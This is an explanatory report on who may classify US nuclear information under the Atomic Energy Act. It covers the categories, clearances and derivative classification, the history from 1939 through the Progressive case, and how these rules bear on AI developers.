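# Who can classify nuclear information, and how AI developers should handle it

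## What nuclear information is restricted, and what classifying it means

Nuclear information is knowledge about atomic weapons, the materials that fuel them, and the reactors that make or consume those materials. Much of it is public. Physics textbooks explain fission, and companies that want to build a power reactor send regulators long descriptions of it. Governments keep some of the rest secret and limit who may receive other parts. The United States does this under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, and under presidential orders that cover government secrets in general. These rules now affect companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), because their systems can generate text about nuclear technology, process documents about it, and be used by the laboratories that design the weapons.

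Reactors and weapons both get their energy from splitting heavy atoms, and the enrichment process that prepares uranium for most power plants can also prepare it for a bomb. According to the Department of Energy (DOE) booklet *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a power reactor turns the energy of fission into electricity, while a production reactor uses fission neutrons to make nuclear materials.

### The categories

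Congress dealt with this overlap by restricting a broad range of information. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes the 1946 Act as the first US statute to set up a program for restricting the spread of information. The Act's central category is Restricted Data (RD). Under *Part 1045* (2018) of the Code of Federal Regulations, DOE's rulebook for nuclear classification, RD means all data on the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, or on the use of that material to produce energy. The U.S. Code's *50 USC 47f* defines special nuclear material as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and anything else the government adds under the Act.

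The literal wording of the definition's part about energy covers every nuclear power station. Ordinary reactor engineering is excluded only because the definition ends with an exception for data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. DOE's booklet lists all information on the design and operation of commercial, test and research reactors as declassified. That listing does not cover warship reactors, so a document about a civilian plant can still reveal classified information if it compares the plant with a naval one.

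Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) is still classified, despite its name. After 1946, soldiers who only stored weapons or planned for their use needed the same clearance as the people who designed them, and the military rotated its staff too quickly for that to work. So in 1954 Congress let DOE's predecessor and the Department of Defense jointly move information from RD to FRD if it mainly concerned military use, such as the number of weapons in the stockpile or where they are stored. Under a 2013 amendment in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, DOE and the Department of Defense can also move weapon design information back into RD.

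Transclassified foreign nuclear information (TFNI) is the equivalent for other countries' programs. DOE and the Director of National Intelligence take it out of RD so that intelligence agencies can work with it more easily. It can come back under the stricter RD rules if a US expert analyzes it, because the analysis may reveal American technology. DOE warns that even "a simple statement on the viability of the design would be enough."

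National Security Information (NSI) is everything that officials classify under a president's order, currently the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Most government secrets, from diplomatic cables to spy satellites, are NSI. The table lists these four categories alongside four kinds of unclassified but controlled information.

| Category | Status | What it covers | Legal source |
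|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data (RD) | Classified | Nuclear weapons, special nuclear material and its use for energy, minus what the government has declassified or moved | Atomic Energy Act, sections 11 and 142 |
| Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) | Classified | Mainly the military use of nuclear weapons | Atomic Energy Act, section 142(d) |
| Transclassified foreign nuclear information (TFNI) | Classified | Other countries' nuclear programs | Atomic Energy Act, section 142(e) |
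| National Security Information (NSI) | Classified | Other defense and foreign policy secrets | Executive Order 13526 |
| Safeguards Information (SGI) | Unclassified, controlled | How licensed nuclear plants and materials are guarded | Atomic Energy Act, section 147 |
| Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) | Unclassified, controlled | Mainly the design and security of government nuclear facilities | Atomic Energy Act, section 148 |
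| Export-controlled technology | Unclassified, controlled | Nuclear know-how that needs authorization before it goes to foreigners | Atomic Energy Act, section 57 b, and general export laws |
| Company-proprietary data | Unclassified, controlled | Trade secrets, including those in license applications | Trade secrets law and the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors |

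Unclassified information can still be restricted. DOE enforces rules against leaking Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) under its *10 CFR Part 1017* (2008), and the Secretary of Energy can impose a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, according to the U.S. Code. Proprietary data differs from the other categories in the table because a leak harms a company's business and not necessarily anyone's security.

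An official can classify information as NSI only if the US government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. RD has no such limit, which is probably the most important fact in the system for an AI company. DOE may classify information that a private person worked out without any government contract, although only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make that decision, and must do so in writing.

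NSI and RD also differ in how long they stay classified. An official who classifies something as NSI must set a date or event for declassifying it, usually no more than 25 years away, with exceptions for things like the names of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. RD has no expiry date, so a document from 1950 that contains RD stays secret until a reviewer with the right authority decides otherwise.

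A president can change the rules for national security information (NSI) by executive order, but changing the definition of Restricted Data (RD) requires an act of Congress. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) criticizes American secrecy for resting almost entirely on executive orders, and names nuclear weapons information as the most notable exception.

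### Levels, clearances and need to know

Every classified fact has a level as well as a category. The level depends on how much harm officials expect from a leak. Top Secret is for information whose release could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, and Secret is for "serious damage". The test for Confidential, the lowest level, is "damage" for NSI and "undue risk to the common defense and security" for RD. People who work with these documents state the level and category together, as in "Secret Restricted Data".

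Documents at the same classification level can require different clearances if they belong to different categories. DOE issues two main clearances, Q and L, which it officially calls access authorizations. The background investigation for a Q matches the one other agencies do for Top Secret, and the investigation for an L matches the one for Secret or Confidential, according to DOE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. An L holder may read Secret NSI and Confidential RD, but Secret RD requires a Q because DOE considers RD more sensitive than NSI. FRD and TFNI were created to follow the looser access rules that apply to NSI. In DOE's booklet, a Q extends to Top Secret RD, while the NRC's rule *Access permitted under "Q" or "L" access authorization* lists only Secret and Confidential RD for a Q.

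People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. The request must come from inside DOE, which must identify a job that requires access, according to the department's *What to Expect When Being Processed* (2022). Before granting access, the government must also investigate the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" under the U.S. Code and decide that access will not endanger the common defense and security. An engineer at an AI company who wants to check whether a model's answer is secret therefore cannot get cleared unless the company first has some arrangement with the government.

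A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information, but they must also have a "need to know", which means their job requires that specific information. For example, a reactor safety specialist with a Q clearance can't look at warhead drawings that their work doesn't require.

If people with access to RD see something in a newspaper or on a website that they think is RD, Part 1045 forbids them to confirm that it is classified or accurate, because an expert's comment can do more damage than the text itself. So a developer who finds an alarming document online cannot check it by asking a friend at a weapons laboratory.

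### Deciding what is secret, and applying a guide

Classification involves two jobs that people often confuse. Someone first has to decide that a fact is secret. Many other people then have to go through reports, emails and drawings and mark the ones that contain it.

For NSI, the first step is original classification, which only the president, the vice president, agency heads and a limited number of officials with delegated power can perform. The equivalent for RD is an initial determination. The director of DOE's Office of Classification makes it for new information, unless the information was privately generated, in which case a higher official decides, as described above. New information that fits the definition of RD is presumed classified even before the director reviews it, whereas information becomes classified as NSI only when an official acts.

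The second job is derivative classification. The main tool is a classification guide, an approved document that lists specific facts and gives the level and category of each. A derivative classifier for RD is a trained person who compares a document with the guide and marks it to match, and may do so only in his or her areas of expertise. An existing document with markings on each paragraph can replace the guide. The derivative classifier may not decide that something new is secret, and needs a separate delegation to declassify anything.

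When no guide covers a case, the classifier has to pass the question up through the agency, and if nobody finds guidance, it goes to DOE's director. The director has 30 days to work out whether existing guidance applies and 90 days from receipt to report on a new determination. In the meantime, everyone must protect the document as at least Secret. The process is slow by a software company's standards, and it depends on someone inside the system noticing the problem first.

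Derivative decisions far outnumber original ones. Harper cites figures from the government's Information Security Oversight Office that show 58,501 original decisions across the government in 2017 and 49 million derivative ones, a ratio of more than 800 to one. The office stopped publishing these figures after that year because the agencies' data were so poor, but the gap is so wide that even large counting errors wouldn't close it. Nearly all day-to-day classification therefore consists of looking things up.

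The rules also distinguish information, meaning facts, data or knowledge, from the "matter" that carries it. DOE's definition of matter covers any physical form, including paper, email and electronic data, whether stored or sent. A guide sets out which information is classified, and a derivative classifier marks the matter that carries it.

Documents and other material can be classified even when no single fact in them is. This can happen by association, when two unclassified facts, put together in a particular way, make a classified statement. It can also happen by compilation, when someone gathers many similar unclassified items and the selection, arrangement or completeness of the collection adds enough value to merit protection. A derivative classifier can classify a compilation of RD only if a classification guide has an entry for it; otherwise, the director decides.

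### The other meaning of "classify"

In machine learning, "classify" has a different meaning. A classifier is a program that reads an input and attaches a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". AI companies run classifiers on conversations with their models to label each one as concerning or benign. "Misuse detector" is a clearer name for classifiers used this way.

A misuse detector's label has no legal force. Whether the detector flags a conversation about reactors or passes it as benign, the label doesn't classify or declassify any of the information. It is a guess about what the user intends or how dangerous the text looks, and the company can change the threshold whenever it wants. A determination by DOE's director, by contrast, changes what people may legally do with the information.

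DOE's booklet is the closest thing the government has to a misuse detector, since both are forms of screening. It lists key words and subject areas so that staff at other agencies can spot documents that might hold RD or FRD. The opening page carries a warning that the book "will not help you determine what is and what isn't classified." Readers who find a match are supposed to refer the document to DOE.

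### What AI developers have to do with it

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. To build one, a developer adjusts billions of numbers in the program, called weights, until its predictions fit an enormous collection of text, called the training data. Further training gets the model to answer questions and to refuse some of them. Nobody can read the training data directly from the weights, although a model sometimes reproduces passages of it word for word. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can filter every answer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model without the filters. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. For a language model, testers try to get dangerous answers out of it before other people do.

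The nuclear rules affect AI developers in four ways. The most discussed is through their models' answers. A model trained only on public text might still combine scattered facts into something that fits the definition of Restricted Data (RD). RD doesn't have to come from the government, so it is no defense that private software wrote the answer on a private computer.

Reactor companies also use AI tools to draft and review the documents they send to the NRC. Problems with this use are more likely to involve security plans that count as SGI, export-controlled technology, or other firms' trade secrets, which are all in the lower half of the table.

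The weapons laboratories have also brought in commercial AI systems. The people who build and use these systems there must have clearances and a need to know. A model given all of a laboratory's information is hard to reconcile with the rule that each person should see only what their job requires.

The remaining way concerns the developers' own employees. An employee who reviews test results and sees an answer that seems like it might help a bomb maker has to decide whether to save it, show it to a colleague, report it or delete it. The employee usually has no clearance, no classification guide and no authority to determine whether the answer is secret.

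## 1939 to 1954: control passes from physicists to a government agency

University physicists were the first to keep nuclear information secret, and they started before any government asked them to. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin proved that neutrons split the uranium nucleus. By March 1939, researchers elsewhere had found that each split releases a great deal of energy and two or three more neutrons, which could then split other atoms. Many physicists realized that this might make a bomb possible, and those who had fled Europe worried that Germany would build one first.

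### The physicists censor themselves

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in February 1939 to stop publishing on fission. Scientists usually get credit for a discovery by publishing it first, so the plan had to protect their claims. According to Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, physicists would still send papers to a journal, which would record the date and withhold the text. The editors of the major journals agreed, but the plan failed that year because communication with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, went badly and some American physicists saw no need for secrecy.

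The US government was not much interested in controlling information, and neither was the Advisory Committee on Uranium it set up in October 1939. At a meeting in April 1940, Admiral H. G. Bowen, a Navy observer, suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. Szilard had already withheld a paper that February. In June the physicist Gregory Breit got the National Research Council, a scientific body, to set up a review committee. Breit's group read papers on fission before publication and sent the sensitive ones to only a few researchers. Their authors could publish them later under the original date.

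One of the withheld papers was about graphite. Many reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split uranium more easily. The paper reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would make an excellent moderator. American scientists later built reactors with it. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and gave up on graphite. They used heavy water instead and never had enough of it for their key experiments.

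Quist thinks the German program "might have been significantly different" if its scientists had seen the American result. A stronger claim would be hard to support. The Germans' main problem was their own mistake, and although the American paper could have helped them find it, nobody knows how far they would have got after correcting it.

The censorship also had gaps. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper on plutonium, but soon afterwards *Physical Review* published a report from Berkeley that contained a clue to using plutonium in a weapon. Some British scientists were so irritated that they had their embassy protest. The censorship itself also revealed information, because a Russian expert noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals had published in 1940 and 1941 and concluded that the United States had classified the subject.

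### Compartments

In June 1940 the uranium committee became part of the new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), led by Vannevar Bush. Most of the NDRC's members were civilian scientists and administrators, and many military officers doubted that such people could keep secrets. To reassure the officers, the members took an oath of allegiance and made chief investigators sign secrecy pledges. The NDRC's civilian administrators also introduced compartmentalization, an early form of today's "need to know" rule, although many Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the military for it.

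The Army took over the bomb project in June 1942, and General Leslie Groves, who ran it, enforced compartmentalization strictly. Staff divided up factory blueprints and spread orders for raw materials among many suppliers so that outsiders couldn't tell what the project was for. Groves also wanted to keep the scientists focused. He later testified that if the leading scientists had known about the whole project, they would have been "frittering from one thing to another."

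Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by keeping American scientists from realizing in 1940 that they could produce enough of the light isotope of uranium for a weapon. British scientists, who did not work in compartments, reached that conclusion and told Washington in 1941. Szilard believed that without the delay, the United States could have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. That date is a guess, and he was campaigning against compartmentalization. But he also described colleagues from other sites coming to his office to tell him things he wasn't supposed to know, because they would rather break the rules than slow down the work.

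A more doubtful story from the project is that workers at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, nearly caused an accidental chain reaction because nobody had told them enough about the danger, and that a visitor from the Los Alamos laboratory happened to warn them in time. Quist reports that the workers knew of the risk and that, according to later measurements, their original equipment would have been safe.

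J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. In a memo described in the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, he tried to find a compromise between Groves's rules and the completely free exchange that most of the scientists preferred.

### Scientists write the first rules for release

On August 11, 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published the physicist Henry Smyth's official account of the project. Quist notes that Smyth and Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Groves, did the final review, and that President Truman approved the release. The government still had to decide what to do with everything else the project had learned, so in early November Groves asked Tolman to draft a policy.

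Tolman formed a committee of seven scientists, including Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. They sent Groves an initial report on November 17, about two weeks after he asked for one. They sent two more in February and June 1946, after consulting the project's main contractors.

According to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from the Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), the committee offered a list that could serve as a temporary declassification guide. Laboratory directors would send documents they wanted to release to a "Responsible Reviewer" for the subject. The reviewer would check each document against the guide and the Army's patent rules, then recommend an action to the Army's declassification office. Groves liked the plan and cleared it with Truman.

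Breit's committee could hold back a paper without asking any official. Tolman's committee wrote the criteria, but it needed approval from a general and a president, and its reviewers could only make recommendations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tolman Reports on Declassification Now Online* calls the committee's reports the first declassification guidance for nuclear weapons information. The reports remained classified until the 1970s.

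### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress still had to decide who would control atomic energy in peacetime. The War Department's proposal, the May-Johnson bill, reached Congress in October 1945. It failed after scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge led opposition to its strict security rules and the power it gave the military. That December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that would have left basic scientific information free and restricted only "related technical information." One witness, W. H. Davis, warned that science and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion."

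Early in 1946 the public learned that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in the United States and Canada. McMahon's bill became law on August 1 without the exemption for basic science, and it gave control to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The scientists who had fought the Army's bill got civilian control, but the law also limited information more strictly than Congress ever had.

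The 1946 definition of Restricted Data (RD) was close to today's. It covered data on weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power, which was nearly everything then known about atomic energy. The only exception was data that the AEC decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security."

Under the 1946 Act, data that fit the definition were restricted from the moment someone produced them, whereas information usually becomes secret only after an official acts. The AEC's job was to decide what to release. People later called this doctrine "born classified" or "born secret." It was meant to address the risk that a new discovery might be too dangerous to leave uncontrolled while officials studied it.

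The doctrine was less strange in 1946 than it sounds now, because the government owned almost all the country's fissionable material and almost all atomic research took place inside its program. The government therefore usually had any new information already. The doctrine became much harder to apply once companies, a magazine and eventually AI developers could produce such information on their own.

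Someone still has to decide whether a particular fact fits the definition of "born secret" information, so secrecy is not automatic in practice. Officials also made an exception for new methods of separating isotopes. Under rules from 1967 and 1972, researchers could work openly on most of these methods until a method showed a reasonable potential to produce useful amounts of nuclear material, at which point information about it became classified.

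Nobody could receive Restricted Data (RD) without a security clearance. People could legally create RD but could not share it without authorization. An inventor without a clearance could lose the right to keep their own work.

Congress worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to protect atomic secrets. Under section 10 of the 1946 Act, someone who disclosed Restricted Data (RD) in order to injure the United States or help a foreign country could get up to 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine. Someone who only had reason to believe that the disclosure would do either could get up to ten years and a $10,000 fine. If the person intended to injure the United States, a court could impose life imprisonment or death, but only if the jury recommended it.

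### Experts advise, the commission decides

The Act also created a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians, who advised the AEC on scientific and technical matters but had no power to release or withhold information.

The physicists' experience was a good argument for agency control. Szilard's plan had failed in 1939 because it needed everyone to agree, whereas an agency with legal powers could bind every researcher in the country. Decisions about secrecy also involved foreign policy, military planning and the future of an industry, on which physicists had no special authority. But the commissioners depended on experts to tell them how useful a fact would be to an enemy, and could now overrule those experts about their own work.

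In March 1950, *Scientific American* was about to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. Few people were better qualified to judge what was safe to print, but the AEC asked the magazine to remove parts of the article. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed the printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed.

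### Opening the door to industry

The 1946 rules made it very hard for private companies to develop nuclear power, because outsiders could generally see RD only if they needed it for national defense work. In 1951 the AEC began letting companies join study groups, and 18 groups existed by December 1954. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower committed the United States to sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries.

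Congress replaced the 1946 Act on August 30, 1954. The new law kept the born-secret doctrine and nearly the same definition of RD, though it added weapon design to that definition. The important changes were to the rules for releasing information. Under the 1946 Act, the AEC could declassify data only if publication would have no adverse effect on the common defense and security. The new law required only that publication pose no "undue risk" to them, so officials could accept a small risk for a good reason. Congress also told the AEC to keep RD under continuous review, and it added "industrial progress" and "public understanding" to the reasons for sharing technical information.

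These changes led to many declassifications, but companies also wanted some of the data that stayed secret. The 1954 Act did not expressly provide for giving them RD for commercial purposes, so the AEC used its administrative powers to start an Access Permit Program on April 20, 1955. The AEC also created the L clearance, which at the time allowed access only to Confidential atomic energy information. The Department of Energy (DOE) took over control of RD in 1977, after a short-lived agency had held it for two years.

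The permit program still exists, under Part 725 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*. Companies organized under US law can apply if they have a business use for RD on civil applications of atomic energy. A potential use is enough for most Confidential data, but for Secret data they must show a need and describe the specific projects involved. A permit normally lasts two years, and every employee who will see the data still needs a personal clearance.

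The rules are strictest for uranium enrichment. Most applicants must show that they have the technical skill and money to take part in large-scale enrichment and are free of foreign control. In return for access, they must send DOE quarterly reports, open their equipment and results to inspection, and license relevant inventions to the government at reasonable royalties. They also need DOE's permission to share RD that they develop themselves under the permit.

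An AI company could in principle apply for a permit, for example to work on reactor technology that is still classified. But a permit would not help it check whether a model had described a weapon correctly, because Part 725 excludes all information on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, as well as everything classified as Top Secret.

### The 2026 amendment that never took effect

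The Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), an amendment announced in May 2026, would have made Part 725 expire on July 13, 2031, unless DOE extended it. The same date applied to Part 1045, the main rulebook for nuclear classification. President Trump had ordered several agencies in 2025 to make their energy regulations expire unless officials renewed them. Many other regulations would have expired after one year, but the Secretary of Energy gave these two five years because they help protect classified information.

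The amendment was supposed to take effect on July 13, 2026. DOE had used a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial rules and had promised to withdraw the amendment if it drew significant objections. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that DOE withdrew it on July 9. Some commenters had argued that regulations could expire even if DOE never gave the public the promised chance to comment.

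On July 15, the official website for federal regulations still showed a notice of recent "changes" to Part 725, but the text contained no expiration date and its latest amendment was from June 2023. The Department of Energy (DOE) could still adopt the plan, because it had published an identical proposal alongside the fast-track rule, and according to Foley & Lardner that proposal was still pending after the withdrawal. If DOE adopts it and later lets Part 725 expire, companies would lose the established procedure for getting a permit. RD would stay secret, because the Atomic Energy Act itself defines it and sets the penalties for disclosing it.

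## 1955 to 1980: private companies, a student and a magazine test the law

For most of the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did not have to find out whether it had any power over nuclear information that originated outside the government. Companies that handled Restricted Data (RD) had contracts or access permits that bound them to the AEC's secrecy rules. After 1960, companies, students and journalists began to produce sensitive information without any such agreement, and AI developers are now in the same position. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, contains much of the record of the resulting disputes. Its appendix on the history of the born-secret doctrine is by Richard Hewlett, the chief historian of the Department of Energy (DOE).

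The AEC's lawyers had seen the problem early. In 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark advised them that Congress had probably meant the law to cover all atomic development, "whether under government sponsorship or otherwise". But Clark admitted that applying the law to private work would be difficult, and suggested that Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words about the source of the information. The AEC sent the letter to the congressional committee in charge of atomic energy, which did nothing.

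### Private companies and the centrifuge

In 1960 several American companies wanted to start research on the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium. The AEC worried that centrifuges might produce weapons material cheaply in small plants that were easy to hide. It could not simply refuse, because private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent work and the US government wanted American firms to compete with them.

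The AEC's staff first proposed giving companies the government's classified centrifuge data in return for their results and licenses to their inventions, terms much like those of today's enrichment permits. The staff noticed that a company that didn't want the data would owe nothing. So in April 1961 the AEC applied the permit terms to centrifuge work "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired." As Hewlett points out, this implied that anyone who researched centrifuges would create RD, even if they had started with nothing secret.

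By 1963 the AEC's classification staff doubted that the permit rule was enough. Some companies had contracts abroad that seemed to fall outside it. Others were developing equipment that was meant for non-nuclear uses but could also help someone make weapons material. The staff drafted a new regulation, Part 26, that would require people to get the AEC's permission before sharing RD they had developed privately. In 1964 the staff also proposed cutting companies off from the government's centrifuge data, because the government's contractors were by then well ahead of private industry. The companies could have continued their own research under the stricter rule.

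The staff considered going further by forbidding private persons to share or receive any RD about centrifuges. They dropped the idea because it would have forced the question of whether the government was taking people's property without due process or compensation.

In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Department of Justice, doubted that Congress had given the AEC the power it claimed in Part 26. He thought controls on private information were so drastic that Congress would have authorized them explicitly. The Act required security checks for the employees of contractors and licensees, which suggested to him that the AEC had no control over people who were neither. The AEC's lawyer, Franklin Parks, admitted that these arguments had "substantial merit" but thought Barrett had ignored how determined Congress was in 1946 to protect the secret of the bomb. The Justice Department eventually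 accepted the regulation on condition that the AEC remove its references to criminal penalties.

When the AEC published the draft in 1967, the New York City Bar Association objected that Congress had never considered private data, because hardly anyone was producing it when the Acts passed. The association called the broad definition of RD "fragile support" for limiting private people's rights and thought the regulation violated the First Amendment. The AEC's lawyers tried to satisfy the critics by defining the restricted subjects more precisely, but other staff members complained that precise definitions left loopholes. After another redraft, the commissioners sent the legal questions out for further study in January 1969, and the AEC never issued Part 26.

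The AEC had assumed since 1947 that it could control private nuclear information, but it tried for five years to put that power into a rule and failed. The failure is a reason to doubt that the AEC had the power, but not proof that it didn't, because no court ruled on the question.

### KMS and the contract that paid nothing

Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, consulted the AEC about the company's work on fusion, the joining of light atoms. KMS hoped to start fusion reactions by firing lasers at small pellets of fuel. The research had a civilian purpose but could also apply to the design of hydrogen bombs, which get much of their energy from fusion. The AEC believed that a private company was again producing information that was secret from birth.

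Without Part 26, the AEC went back to a method from the 1950s, the no-fund contract, under which the government paid the company nothing and the company agreed to follow the secrecy rules. Because the company's duties came from the contract, the AEC avoided the question of what the Act allowed. The AEC's own lawyers had criticized the method two years earlier because it depended on terms that both sides accepted, and they thought negotiation "an inappropriate method of governing." The method could work with a company like KMS, which had come to the AEC on its own initiative, but not with someone who had no interest in an agreement.

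The physicist Keith Brueckner of KMS Fusion applied for a patent on fuel pellets in July 1970. The government treated the application as RD, and the Patent Office kept it under a secrecy order from that October until 1974. A patent examiner then rejected the application under the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids patents on inventions that are "useful solely" in atomic weapons. DOE, whose predecessor had kept the application secret, sided with Brueckner, and in June 1980 an appeals court ruled that the ban didn't apply because the pellets had other uses.

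Brueckner's invention had been a nuclear secret for four years before a court found it patentable as civilian technology. The case settled what someone may patent, but not whether the government had been entitled to keep a private person's idea secret. In 1980 DOE was sponsoring secrecy orders on 76 privately owned patent applications. Inventors who did not apply for a patent still had six months to report to DOE any invention useful for producing special nuclear material or atomic energy.

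### The Nth Country Experiment

The companies were developing new technology, but secrecy could also fail if people rediscovered old secrets from published facts. The government tested this possibility itself. From May 1964 to April 1967, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, ran the Nth Country Experiment. The laboratory wanted to know how hard it would be for the "Nth country", meaning whichever nation might get the bomb next, to design one.

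Livermore hired three physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. They could use only unclassified information, and the laboratory gave them basic computing and technical support. They had to design a weapon that would give a small country real influence abroad if it built a few. They spent about three person-years on the design. Weapons experts at the laboratory apparently judged it credible, although the government has released only a heavily censored summary of their assessment.

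The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about a bomb's basic design would not long delay a country with a few capable physicists. It is weaker evidence about anyone else, because the three had doctorates in the right subject and years to spend, and they did not have to obtain nuclear material or build anything. They also had weapons designers to judge the result, whereas a country without such people could not be sure its design was right. Because the whole project took place inside a government laboratory, it did not test what the law could do about private people who managed the same thing.

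### The student whose paper was probably never classified

John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton University, tried something similar on his own. He had read an argument by the former weapons designer Ted Taylor that the only real barrier to building a crude bomb was getting the plutonium or enriched uranium. To support this argument, Phillips designed a bomb on paper. He handed in the design in May 1976, and his adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him an A. Dyson had told him not to expect any classified information, and Phillips relied on his own calculations, declassified books and reports, and telephone calls in which he misled companies about why he was asking.

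Lange wrote in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in Princeton's alumni magazine, that the affair taught the public that there were "really no nuclear secrets left." The student's paper could not prove that much. Dyson later wrote that the sketch was too rough for anyone to say whether the bomb would explode, but he was frightened by how quickly a 20-year-old had collected the information. Some of it was also less public than the story suggests, since companies gave it to a caller who had lied to them.

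According to Time magazine, the federal government had to classify the paper. Zhang and Henderson repeat the claim in *AI “Born Secret”?*, an article about how the Atomic Energy Act might apply to AI, and add that the government made the paper illegal to distribute, but they give no source. The paper was probably never classified. Dyson took it out of circulation himself, and neither the FBI nor any other agency seized it. Lange does not mention any classification. In his comments on the House report, Representative Paul McCloskey, a California Republican, named three private citizens whose work DOE had classified. Phillips was not among them, although he was much better known than any of the three.

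Retellings also exaggerated other parts of the story. Time reported that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips, but in Lange's account they telephoned to ask for a copy and Phillips politely refused.

Under the born-secret doctrine, parts of the paper could have been RD even if no official ever read it, and nobody seems to have made an official finding either way. His case therefore shows only that the government could leave such a paper alone, even a famous one, though it did act in the next case.

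### The *Progressive* case

Howard Morland was a freelance writer who specialized in energy and nuclear weapons. Early in 1979 he finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. He had read published material and interviewed scientists and DOE employees. The government never argued that he had stolen documents or had access to classified ones.

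The magazine's editors thought government secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security, and they hoped the article would help the public debate nuclear policy. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a Physics Today review of a book on nuclear secrecy, places Morland among "secret seekers" who believed that taking nuclear secrets from the state served democracy and peace.

On February 27, 1979, DOE received a copy of the article to check for technical accuracy. Its reviewers decided that parts of the article were RD, and on March 1 the department's general counsel telephoned the editors and asked them not to publish it. DOE then offered to cut and rewrite the sensitive parts. The editors refused, and the Justice Department went to court. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on March 9. On March 26, after a closed hearing, he issued a preliminary injunction, which barred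 publication until the court decided the case.

The government relied on two provisions of the Atomic Energy Act. One banned disclosing RD with "reason to believe" that it would harm the United States or help a foreign nation. The other let the government ask a court to stop someone who was about to break the law. Eight years earlier, in 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to ban two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and several justices had pointed out that Congress had never authorized such a ban. The government argued that the two provisions together supplied the authorization missing in that case.

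#### Can public facts add up to a secret?

Morland argued that his facts were already public. The magazine cited the case of Edmund Heine, who had gathered information on American aircraft production from magazines, catalogs and conversations and sent it to Germany. A federal appeals court overturned Heine's espionage conviction in 1945 because anyone willing to take the trouble could lawfully have found the same material.

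The government admitted that some of the information in the article was public but claimed that the article was dangerous because it presented concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another." Its lawyers cited a recent case about the investigation of Martin Luther King's murder, in which a researcher wanted the government to release names it had removed from its files because he could already work out many of them. The court said that a name does not become public just because an expert can piece it together.

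Warren agreed with the government on two grounds. He concluded that the article contained concepts "vital to the operation of the hydrogen bomb" that he could not find in public sources. He added that even where the facts were public, the court had to recognize the skill Morland needed to select and combine the relevant ones. The House Committee on Government Operations concluded that the way Morland had compiled the information decided the case. That probably goes too far, because Warren had also found something new in the article. He might still have stopped the article if every fact in it had been easy to find and only the arrangement had been Morland's, but his opinion does not establish that he would have.

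#### "Reason to believe"

The magazine and the government also disagreed about the state of mind that the law requires. The magazine argued that the government had to show that someone would actually use the information to hurt the United States. Warren held that the government had met its burden. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, writing, "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it could help a "medium size nation" avoid dead ends and develop a hydrogen bomb sooner.

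Zhang and Henderson notice that once Warren had decided the information could be damaging, he appeared to take for granted that the publisher had reason to believe it was. On that reading, the requirement protects almost nobody who publishes something dangerous, however good their motives. It is hard to tell from this case how far Warren would have taken this, because DOE had told the editors directly that publication would injure the country, and they could hardly claim they had never considered it. People who had received no such warning would have a better argument.

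#### Free speech

American courts are more reluctant to block publication in advance than to punish it afterward. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court suggested an exception for information such as wartime troop movements. Warren decided that technical information about the hydrogen bomb was comparable, because a nuclear war could begin without warning. He also thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to deaths on an enormous scale, and that the public could debate nuclear policy without knowing how the bomb was built.

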